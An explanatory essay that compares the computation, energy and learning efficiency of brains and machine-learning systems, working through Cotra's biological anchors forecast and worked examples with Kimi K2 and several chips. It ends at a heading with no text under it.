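# Hardware, algorithmic, data and architectural efficiency in comparisons of brains and machines

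## From brain computation to a forecast of training compute

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The forecaster adjusts this estimate for machines being more or less efficient than brains, then works out when developers could pay for that much computation. The starting biological quantity is called a biological anchor, and the adjustment factor is called the efficiency multiplier. Computation is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because the amounts are so large, forecasters write them in powers of ten, with 1e15 for a one followed by fifteen zeros, and call a factor of ten an order of magnitude.

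The right multiplier depends on what one compares. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the human brain and Nvidia's H100, a chip for machine learning, at about the same rate, 1e15 FLOP/s. But the brain draws 20 watts and the chip 700, so the brain does 35 times as much computation per joule. Neither figure measures learning efficiency, where the gap looks wider still. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that the language model GPT-3 went through about 3,000 years' worth of human reading in training, and judged that it was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job.

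Ajeya Cotra wrote that report as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It forecasts when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning a single model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (The "TAI" in the title stands for transformative AI.) Her forecast uses two efficiency multipliers, ten and a thousand, which scale different quantities.

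### Training a model and running it

A neural network consists of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. One run through the recipe is called a forward pass. In the simplest networks, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per pass, so a network with twice the parameters needs twice the FLOP. Developers have to train a network before it is useful. During training, a program feeds the network many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Open Philanthropy describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that programmers would not know how to write by hand.

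Training a model takes far more computation than running it because training uses so many examples. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an essay that summarises Cotra's report, GPT-3 would have needed tens to hundreds of years of training on the kind of computer that can run it. The brain's FLOP/s is a measure of the computation needed for running. Estimating the compute needed to train a comparable machine takes further assumptions, and most of the argument about brain-based forecasts is about those assumptions.

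The comparison also has to adjust for speed, since a computer can run the same network fast or slowly. Cotra therefore counts a model's computation per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. Epoch AI, a research group, quotes her example in its visual guide to the report. People read three or four words a second, so a model that runs on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second performs about as many FLOP per subjective second as a person does.

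### The anchors and the price of computation

Cotra takes about 1e15 FLOP/s as her central value for the brain's computation, drawing on a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy that considered four ways to estimate it. She then sets out six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

- The three neural network anchors assume a model that runs on about as much computation as the brain, has as many parameters as existing networks of that size would have, and needs as much training data as current trends imply. They differ in how long each training example lasts.
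- The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running cost but supposes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8.
- The lifetime anchor equates training with the computation that one human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor equates it with the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons.

The other half of the forecast concerns money. Astral Codex Ten calculates that a training run of 1e33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, when a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI adds that she expected this decline to level off after six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that every two to three years algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She expected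 spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model becomes affordable when the falling cost of training it meets this rising budget. The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that these dates now look late, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed.

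### The formula

For the neural network and genome anchors, Cotra calculates the training requirement as

Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much data the model has to process before one can tell whether a small change to it made its performance better or worse. F × H is the computation per training example. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of examples, where P is the parameter count and K and α are constants that determine how that number grows with P. In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Because α is below one, the number of examples grows more slowly than the parameter count, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the examples.

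That worked example concerns a model that could pick up a new video game as fast as a person can. She supposes a network of 3e9 parameters, smaller than a mouse's brain, running on 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, with a horizon of one subjective hour. The answer is 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (The report prints 1e11 in the place of P, but 2e25 is what follows from 3e9.)

In the neural network anchors, Cotra derives the parameter count, P, from F, the model's FLOP per subjective second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and she expects a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second. She chose the second range because a synapse fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reaction times are between 100 and 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to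 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses a ratio of about 30, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second has 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Cotra was least sure of H, the horizon length. A model that answers customer service calls might have a horizon no longer than a call, and probably much shorter, because it mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word. But Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn how to learn, acquiring new skills about as efficiently as a human does. She doubts that researchers could write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to find it, as natural selection did. Feedback in natural selection came once per generation, which suggests horizons of months or years.

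Most tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to skills with horizons ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

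She deals with this by splitting the neural network hypothesis into three equal bands.

| Anchor | Horizon length (subjective time) | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
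| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Lifetime | does not enter | 1e28 | 5% |
| Evolution | does not enter | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Epoch AI's account of the report differs in places. It gives the short horizon 15%, with a median of 1e32, and the long horizon 20%, with a median of 1e37. Cotra's own text puts the lower limit of the long band at 8.8 subjective hours, which looks like a mistake, because her stated median of one year only fits a range starting at 1.7 weeks.

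The medians also do not follow exactly from the formula. With F at 1e16, P at 3e14, the constants above and a horizon of 32 seconds (the middle of the short band), the product is about 2e32, roughly twenty times her figure. The two need not agree, because she multiplied whole probability distributions rather than middle values, but a factor of twenty suggests that these numbers are imprecise.

### The factor of ten

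The first multiplier is part of F. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s and that the transformative model would use about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, so she assumes that a machine would need ten times the brain's computation to do the same work. Her report describes this factor as a modest adjustment for how sophisticated the network designs of 2020 seemed.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the factor of ten rests on two comparisons. The first is between evolved systems and engineered ones that do the same job. Cotra cites a finding by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the report, that human artefacts tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts. The second is between AI models and animals whose brains perform a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, used about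 as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and Cotra found the two about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten says it has no idea what that means ("Impressive at what?"), and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. Cotra also did not rely on the exact value of ten, which is the centre of a distribution that extends about three orders of magnitude to each side.

Because Cotra derives P from F, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run also has ten times the parameters, and so needs 6.3 times as many examples. The training requirement therefore rises by a factor of 63, close to the two orders of magnitude that she gives for the effect. The genome anchor uses the same F but takes its parameter count from biology, so there a tenfold increase in F raises the training requirement only tenfold.

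The evolution anchor's median is the product of about 1e16 seconds since the first neurons and 1e25 FLOP/s across all the animals alive at a given time, with no upward shift. Cotra thought developers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways, such as using smaller populations, but she left the figure unchanged, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation.

### The factor of a thousand

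The second multiplier applies to the lifetime anchor, which does not use the formula. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for the 1e9 seconds between birth and age 32 performs 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar. Cotra then raises the median by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27. She says she chose the size of this shift "somewhat arbitrarily", but explains why it should be larger than the factor of ten.

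Data is part of the explanation. By her count, GPT-3 learned from about 100 human lifetimes of experience, OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, from 200, and AlphaStar from 10,000, yet none of them was close to transformative. The compounding effect already described is another part. If a machine needs a larger model than the brain, it also needs more data to train that model, so a multiplier on total training computation has to cover both increases.

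She also compares the brain's FLOP/s to the energy an organ uses while it works, and a lifetime of computation to the energy needed to build the organ. In Christiano's comparisons, human products were three to five orders of magnitude worse than their biological counterparts on manufacturing, but only one to three worse on energy use. Lastly, babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces, physical objects or the structure of language. Researchers would have to build that into a machine by trial and error, or use more computation for the machine to learn it.

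A further adjustment, unrelated to the relative efficiency of brains and machines, raises the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP. Cotra's distribution for the lifetime anchor gave a sizeable probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020. She argues that if so little were enough, some company would have trained a transformative model by then, or at least one with a massive economic effect. So she sets the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, to about zero, discounts the range from 1e23 to 1e27 by a steadily shrinking amount, and applies no discount above 1e27. This removes about 30% of the anchor's probability.

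The direct product is 1e24, but readers who know the report through Epoch AI's guide may think it is 1e27. The guide presents 1e27 as the result of "plugging in the numbers" for the brain, then reports a median of 1e28. The 1e27 figure already includes the multiplier of a thousand.

The two multipliers therefore measure different quantities. Ten is a ratio of the computation needed to run each system, and a thousand is a ratio of the total computation used for learning. The neural network anchors also imply a ratio of total learning computation, though Cotra never enters it as a multiplier. Her short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP is ten million times the raw lifetime figure. A factor of ten comes from the model using more computation per subjective second. The remaining factor of a million comes from more experience, because 1e31 FLOP at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second is 1e15 subjective seconds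 of training, while Cotra counts a human lifetime as 1e9.

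## Five measures of efficiency and how they multiply

Cotra's multipliers of ten and a thousand both concern amounts of computation. Other writers comparing brains with machines use "efficiency" to refer to energy, the size of the network, or the amount of experience it learns from. Five measures cover most of these meanings.

| Measure | Unit | What a fair comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | operations per joule | what counts as an operation, the workload, and which equipment's energy one includes |
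| Run-time compute efficiency | operations per task | the task and how well the system performs it |
| Parameter efficiency | adjustable weights | the level of performance and the precision of each weight |
| Sample efficiency | examples | the level of performance, the learner's prior knowledge, the quality of the examples and what counts as one |
| Training compute efficiency | total operations during learning | the level of performance, the starting point and which parts of development one includes |

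A higher figure is better for hardware efficiency. The other four figures are amounts that the system needs, so lower is better.

The conditions in the last column can matter a great deal. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They measured the chips' power draw, then multiplied it by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the servers and by 1.2 for cooling and other building overheads. The data centre therefore used about 2.1 times as much energy as its chips, so counting the whole building roughly halves the hardware efficiency of the same run. They also found that 82% of the project's chip-hours went to experiments, failed runs and tests of alternative designs, so counting the whole project gives a figure for training compute more than five times as high as counting only the final runs.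 Similarly, the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain leaves out the heart and lungs that keep it supplied, and a tally of one person's lifetime leaves out the brain's evolution.

Efficiency figures also depend on whether one fixes the level of performance or the amount of computation. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI claimed that training its Kimi K3 model was about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, measured by how much the model improved for a given amount of computation. Training compute efficiency, as defined here, instead counts the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The two figures can differ a lot because performance usually rises slowly as computation grows. To match a model that improved 2.5 times as much, the older method might need far more than 2.5 times the computation.

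A learner's sample efficiency is hard to separate from the quality of its data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean language model whose main training used about 8.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its predecessor used about 10 trillion, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. Its developers credit better processing of the training text, so the new model may be no better than its predecessor at learning from the same page. A fair test of two learners would give them the same data, which is hard to arrange for a language model and a child.

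### Why architecture has no unit

Architecture is the way a system arranges its weights and operations. The table omits it because, unlike the number of weights a design needs, the design itself is not a quantity. When engineers change an architecture, the effect appears in one or more of the five measures.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two language models of similar size trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One is dense, meaning that all of its 32 billion parameters process every token. The other is a mixture of experts. It divides most of its 36 billion parameters into groups, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few experts for each token, so only 4.7 billion parameters are active at a time. At the end of the main training run, the mixture of experts scored 1.2 to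 3.7 points lower than the dense model on four standard benchmarks. The two models are therefore close in parameter efficiency and sample efficiency, but the mixture of experts used about a seventh of the computation, both in training and in use.

An architectural choice can also improve one measure and worsen another. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI reports that doubling the number of attention heads, the components that let a model relate each token to earlier ones, reduced prediction error by 0.5% to 1.2% with the same number of training tokens. But it also increased the computation needed to run the model on texts of 128,000 tokens by 83%, so Moonshot kept the smaller number.

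### Cannell's list

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for a learning machine of its size and power. He uses six measures of efficiency: energy, space, speed, circuit, learning and software. Two of them directly match measures in the table. Energy efficiency, in operations per joule, is the table's hardware efficiency, and learning efficiency is its sample efficiency.

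Circuit efficiency means the size of a circuit, and the number of steps it takes, for a basic task such as recognising an object. It combines parameter efficiency with something close to run-time compute efficiency. The match with run-time compute efficiency is inexact because much of Cannell's evidence concerns sequential steps. People recognise images in 100 milliseconds to a second, which he calculates is time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. That delay is impressively short, but a huge number of synapses can work in parallel during each step, so the total computation may still be large.

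Space efficiency (operations per unit of area or volume) and speed efficiency (the delay on a task) matter when building a machine. For example, longer wires use more energy, and a dense chip that runs fast overheats. But given the energy per operation, neither measure changes the total energy or the total number of operations. Cotra uses the subjective second to remove speed from her comparison for much the same reason.

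Cannell's article leaves out software efficiency, which is how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks. In the five measures, it counts as part of the level of performance, which must be held fixed for a fair comparison.

His list has no separate entry for training compute efficiency, the measure closest to Cotra's factor of a thousand. This omission matters for his forecasts. He estimates that one could train about 1,000 brain-sized agents on about as many graphics chips (GPUs), in a month or less, for around $1 million. The estimate assumes that we already know the brain's remaining secrets, meaning that the machine learns as efficiently as a brain.

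### The identity

Comparisons of total energy are common but hard to interpret. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) notes that training a leading language model took about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as a human brain uses in six years. The total alone does not show whether the chips wasted energy on each operation or the training used too many operations.

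To separate them, start with the total energy, which is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. The number of operations is the computation per example multiplied by the number of examples. The computation per example is, in turn, the average number of operations per parameter multiplied by the number of parameters. Putting these together gives

Energy to learn = (joules per FLOP) × (FLOP per parameter per example) × (parameters) × (examples)

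Joules per FLOP is the inverse of hardware efficiency. The other three factors multiply to give training compute and have the same structure as Cotra's formula, though she then multiplies by dollars per FLOP instead of joules per FLOP.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot predict how changing one factor affects another. Cotra's formula adds such a prediction by assuming that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters.

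For a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the second factor is about 6. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, accounts for the other four. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because at each layer the program has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens.

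*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss language model, provides a check on the rule. The developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule predicts 6.3e24 FLOP. They estimate 6.74e24, about 7% more. The difference probably comes from attention, where the model multiplies token representations by one another as well as by parameters.

### The split for a brain and Kimi K2

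Markovic and colleagues use figures of 20 watts and 1e15 synapses for the brain. If each synapse performs about one operation per second, then by age 32, or about 1e9 seconds, the brain has performed 1e24 operations, the same as Cotra's raw lifetime figure. It has used 2e10 joules, or 2e-14 joules per operation. Counting each second as one example gives 1e9 examples. These are round numbers, and the operation count in particular could easily be off by a factor of ten.

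The machine in this comparison is Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for any token. The paper *Kimi K2* reports that the main training run used 15.5 trillion tokens. Applying the rule of six to the active parameters gives 3.0e24 FLOP.

The energy per operation has to be estimated from another model's training run. *Apertus* reports that its run used about 5 gigawatt-hours, or 1.8e13 joules, which works out to 2.7e-12 joules per FLOP. Apertus and Kimi K2 were trained on Nvidia chips of the same generation, so the rate should be roughly right for both. At that rate, Kimi K2's training took 8e12 joules.

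| Factor | Brain, birth to age 32 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joules per operation | 2e-14 | 2.7e-12 | 130 |
| Operations per weight per example | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Weights in use | 1e15 | 3.3e10 | 1/31,000 |
| Examples | 1e9 seconds | 1.55e13 tokens | 15,500 |
| **Total operations** | 1e24 | 3.0e24 | 3 |
| **Total energy** | 2e10 J | 8e12 J | 400 |

The machine used about 400 times as much energy as the brain, but only about three times as much computation. The remaining factor of 130 comes from the machine's less efficient hardware. If the same training run had used chips as efficient as the brain, it would have taken 6e10 joules, or about 17 megawatt-hours.

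The hardware factor is imprecise. The estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours matches 90 days on 4,096 chips at 560 watts each. *Apertus* also puts the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. At the same power, that is only 3.4 gigawatt-hours, which makes the factor 90. Also counting the rest of the data centre, as Morrison and colleagues do, would raise the factor.

The factor of three in computation results from two very large differences that nearly cancel, so it doesn't show that Kimi K2 learned almost as efficiently as a person. Kimi K2 used about 31,000 times fewer weights than the brain and 15,500 times as many examples, with six operations per weight where the brain had one. Other models give similar ratios. By the rule of six, the Korean A.X K2 used 1.6e24 FLOP and the largest K2-Horizon model 2.1e24. (Despite their names, neither is related to Kimi K2.) With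 Apertus included, the ratios range from about two to seven. They depend on training budgets as well as on how well the models learn. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on ten times as many tokens, its ratio would have been 30.

The difference in weights depends on whether one counts all the parameters that Kimi K2 stores or only the active ones. Stored parameters seem the fairer choice because the figure for the brain includes every synapse. By that count, Kimi K2 has about 1,000 times fewer weights than the brain. Operations per parameter per token then fall from 6 to 0.19, which leaves the total unchanged. The gap narrows further if one counts bits. Cannell estimates that the brain has 2e14 synapses that store about 5 bits each. Kimi K2 uses 16 bits per parameter in training, so its weights hold about a sixtieth as many bits.

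Kimi K2 uses less computation at run time than the brain does. A forward pass takes two operations per active parameter, which for Kimi K2 is 6.5e10 FLOP per token. At four tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, it needs about 2.6e11 FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times less than the brain's 1e15. However, the brain is also seeing, hearing and controlling a body.

The most serious limit of the example is that the two systems can do different things. Kimi K2 solved about 66% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, which most adults could not do. But it cannot cook a meal or learn a job over several months as a new employee does. So the factor of three is a ratio of the computation each system used. It would be a ratio of training compute efficiencies only if both had reached the same level of performance.

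The gap in examples also depends on how much experience counts as one example. Cannell divides a life into steps of 200 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to read a word or glance at an image. Compared with one-second steps, this gives the brain five times as many examples and a fifth of the operations per synapse for each one. The gap in examples shrinks from a factor of 15,500 to 3,100, while total computation and energy stay the same. Counting the bits that reach the learner could even reverse the gap. Cannell puts a lifetime of sensory input at about 1e15 bits and GPT-3's training text at 1e12. At that rate, Kimi K2's larger training set comes to 4e13.

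### Three imagined machines

Suppose engineers copied a newborn's brain into a computer, synapse by synapse, and the copy then grew up as the child would have. If the chips used 130 times as much energy per operation as a brain, the copy would need 2.7e12 joules to reach the age of 32. But it would have the same number of weights as the original, learn from the same experience and perform the same number of operations. Someone who looked only at its energy use might conclude that it learns badly, even though it learns exactly as well as a person.

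In practice, the copy would probably also perform more operations than the brain. Cannell calculates that a GPU system running a single brain-sized network at 100 cycles a second would draw about 300 kilowatts just to fetch the weights from memory, which is 30,000 times his figure of 10 watts for the brain. A factor of 200 arises because the system fetches every weight 100 times a second, while the average synapse, by his estimate, is active only once every two seconds. This factor belongs to run-time compute efficiency, because a better program would skip the inactive synapses. The remaining factor of 150 is the extra energy per operation. It depends on the workload as well as the chips, because many copies running together could share each fetch. Cannell thinks 1,000 agents running this way would need no more than about 1 kilowatt each.

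A hypothetical poor learner on perfect chips has as many weights as a brain and uses as little energy per operation, but it needs 130 times as much experience to reach the same level. It uses 2.7e12 joules, the same as the emulation, so a comparison of total energy cannot distinguish the two. Better chips would solve the emulation's problem, but the poor learner needs a better way of learning. A forecast in FLOP, like Cotra's, would need a multiplier of 1 for the emulation (if it skips silent synapses) and 130 for the poor learner.

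Finally, suppose a machine has the brain's hardware and number of weights but goes over each example a hundred times. If it reaches the level of a 32-year-old after 1e7 seconds of experience, which is less than four months, its sample efficiency is a hundred times a person's. Its training compute is the same as a person's, because it processes 1e9 seconds of material in total. So "examples" in the identity has to mean the number of distinct examples multiplied by the average number of passes over each.

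Existing systems make the same trade. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games, reaches human level after only two hours of play. Cannell points out that it also evaluates a huge number of imagined positions, about as many as simpler programs learn from, so he sees no comparable saving in the number of positions it has to process.

When a language model rewrites training text, it becomes harder to say how many examples the text contains. *Kimi K2* describes a test in which an early version of the model learned from the same encyclopaedia text in three ways, and then answered short factual questions. It got 23.8% right after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions. All three methods processed about the same amount of text, so they used about the same training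 compute. The ten versions count as ten examples if one counts texts, or as one example repeated ten times if one counts the facts in them. The training compute of the model that learned from the new versions also excludes the operations a language model used to write them.

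## Energy per operation

The comparison of a brain with Kimi K2 put the machine's hardware behind by a factor of 130, but it relied on one training run and a round number for the brain. In one of the machine-and-organism comparisons that Cotra cites, Paul Christiano compared the brain more directly with the V100, an Nvidia chip for machine learning. By his figures, the chip performs 5e13 FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. The chip therefore performs 1.7e11 FLOP per joule and the brain performs 5e13, which is 300 times as many.

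Christiano thought that this overstated the gap by about an order of magnitude, and he gave three reasons.

- The V100 moves more data per operation than a simulation of a brain would need. He thought chips could do almost ten times as much arithmetic for the same amount of communication.
- The V100 works with 16-bit numbers, but 8 bits are probably a better match for what the brain does. He counts this as a factor of 4.
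- He considered 1,000 TFLOP/s an aggressive estimate for the brain, and his range went down to 100.

Applied in full, these corrections multiply to almost 400, which would close the gap. Christiano's best guess was more cautious. He put silicon about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 30) behind the brain in power efficiency, and attributed the remaining order of magnitude to how chips structure computation, which makes them easier to program. Engineers could recover that factor of ten with a different design, even if transistors never improved.

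### The same sum for a newer chip

In 2024, Nvidia announced the B200, a data-centre chip that draws about 1,000 watts. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the chip and the top and bottom of Christiano's range for the brain.

| Precision | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP per joule | Brain's lead at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain's lead at 1e14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25e15 | 2.25e12 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 8-bit | 4.5e15 | 4.5e12 | 11 | 1.1 |
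| 4-bit | 9e15 | 9e12 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

The chip is ahead in the bottom right corner. Each halving of precision doubles the operations per joule, whereas Christiano expected it to quadruple them. The difference is probably because the energy to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while the energy to move them grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

These are peak ratings, and real workloads fall well short of them. Nvidia rated the V100 at up to 125 TFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and with that figure Christiano's gap would have been a factor of 120 rather than 300. The H100's peak rating is about 1.4e12 FLOP per joule, but the Apertus training run, on chips of the same generation, achieved about a quarter of that. If the B200 also achieves a quarter of its peak, the brain is closer to 90 times as energy-efficient at 16 bits, rather than 22 times.

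### Why the brain's figure is uncertain

Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs per joule. Physiologists can measure its power use, about 20 watts, but researchers have to assume how many operations it performs per second. If the assumed FLOP/s is ten times too high, the estimate of the brain's hardware efficiency is also ten times too high.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, examines an extreme estimate by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a million million times the brain's power. Computers then in use needed about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so Sandberg calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4e20 operations per second. That is 400,000 times Christiano's figure for the brain. Sandberg comments that assuming a number of operations and then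 calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

The error cancels in estimates of energy per task. Suppose the brain's true rate is 1e14 FLOP/s and a forecaster assumes 1e15. The forecaster will underestimate the brain's energy per operation by a factor of ten and overestimate the number of operations per task by the same factor, so the product, energy per task, is still correct. But a forecast in FLOP uses only the number of operations, so it keeps the whole error.

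### Counting synaptic events

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimated the brain's efficiency from its synapses. The average neuron fires 0.7 times a second, and the brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. If a synapse performs one operation whenever its neuron fires, the brain performs 7e13 to 7e14 operations a second. Dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, usually written as 3.5 to 35 tera-operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Christiano's upper figure for the brain is equivalent to 50 TOPS/W.

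Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with a survey of 170 AI chips. Most fell below the lower end, 3.5, but some, especially those using 4-bit or 8-bit integers, came close to or passed it. If current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

This estimate also assumes that one synaptic event counts as one operation. Cannell allows up to ten operations per event. Chip ratings usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which gives chips a twofold advantage.

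Delbruck and Liu (2019), in *Data-Driven Neuromorphic DRAM-based CNN and RNN Accelerators*, reached a similar figure of about 1e-13 joules per synaptic event, or 10 TOPS/W. They noted that some chips were approaching this, but called the match "a bit misleading". Spikes use a lot of the brain's energy, so each synaptic event probably contributes something useful, while a conventional chip performs every multiplication whether it matters or not. A synaptic event also has complicated dynamics that a multiply-accumulate lacks.

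The rating of their own chip, NullHop, depends heavily on what is counted. NullHop skips multiplications by zero, but its rating of about 3 TOPS/W counts them as if the chip had performed them. This is fair in comparisons with chips that do perform them, but their count for the brain includes only the synaptic events that take place. Including the energy of the separate memory chips that hold the network's weights also halves NullHop's rating, to 1.5 TOPS/W. Fetching a number from such memory takes orders of magnitude more energy than doing arithmetic with it.

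### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy people and machines use to produce language, which avoids counting operations. People usually speak at about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp took published energy measurements for 12 language models running on Nvidia chips and assumed two tokens per word. As a group, the models used clearly less energy per word than people.

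A rough calculation for Kimi K2 is consistent with this. The model performs 6.5e10 FLOP per token, so it would use about 0.18 joules per token, or 0.35 joules per word, at the energy per operation of the Apertus run. The true figure is probably higher, because running a model tends to use a chip less efficiently than training does.

The result depends heavily on serving many users at once. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory but only 50 megabytes of shared cache near its arithmetic units, so it has to read a model's weights from main memory again for every token. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 10 gigabytes. Reading them at the H100's 3.3 terabytes per second takes 3 milliseconds, and a chip drawing its full 700 watts would use 2.1 joules in that time. That comes to about 4 joules per word, not far below what a person uses. A model ten times the size would need about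 40 joules per word.

Data centres avoid most of this cost by batching, which means loading the weights once and using them for many requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E(b) = (m × b + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy for loading the weights, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k is 2.1 joules, a batch of 100 reduces the loading cost to about 0.02 joules per token. In return, each user waits longer for the next word. A brain achieves its efficiency on a single stream of thought, so the comparison is much less favourable to a machine that works alone, such as a robot.

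No chip in the survey could hold all of the brain's synaptic weights either. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at 4.7 bits per synapse. The largest memory among the 170 systems was 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less.

The figure of 6 joules includes the energy for seeing, hearing and keeping the body running, which Olin-Ammentorp argues is fair because a person cannot switch those functions off. It leaves out time spent thinking before writing, though, and someone who thinks for an hour and then writes 100 words uses 720 joules per word. Energy per task is a better measure for comparing work, and it can give very different results. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour, while a 250-watt computer that takes ten microseconds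 uses 0.0025 joules. Hardly any of that difference comes from the energy per operation.

Olin-Ammentorp considers learning the widest remaining gap, and estimates that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. The human figure covers the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, or 22 megawatt-hours over that time. Counting only the brain's 20 watts, as in the estimate for speech, gives 4.4 megawatt-hours. People can also immediately use what they learn, and the brain changes only the regions involved in an experience, whereas the standard way of training a language model adjusts all of its parameters.

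### Why brains use so little energy

*Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, *Current Biology*, 2026) groups explanations of the brain's energy efficiency under architecture, signalling and learning. In the brain's architecture, a synapse both stores a weight and applies it, which reduces the energy per operation because the weight never has to be moved. Sparse signalling instead reduces the number of operations. Sandberg cites a calculation that if the average neuron fired more than 3.1 times a second, spiking would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Learning rules that change only the relevant synapses also reduce the number of operations.

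Toyoizumi and colleagues also stress that the brain's energy use is very stable, whatever it is doing. They suggest that brains limit the energy needed for active processing by making good use of background activity that resembles rest. If so, most of the 6 joules per word is energy the brain would use even if the person stayed silent.

According to Sandberg, maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and their supporting cells takes about 38% of the brain's energy, spikes take about 13%, and releasing and recycling transmitters takes about 1%. Delbruck and Liu, by contrast, assume that synaptic events use most of the energy. If signalling uses only a seventh of the brain's 20 watts, the brain's signalling hardware is seven times as efficient as the usual figure implies.

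### Is the brain near the physical limit?

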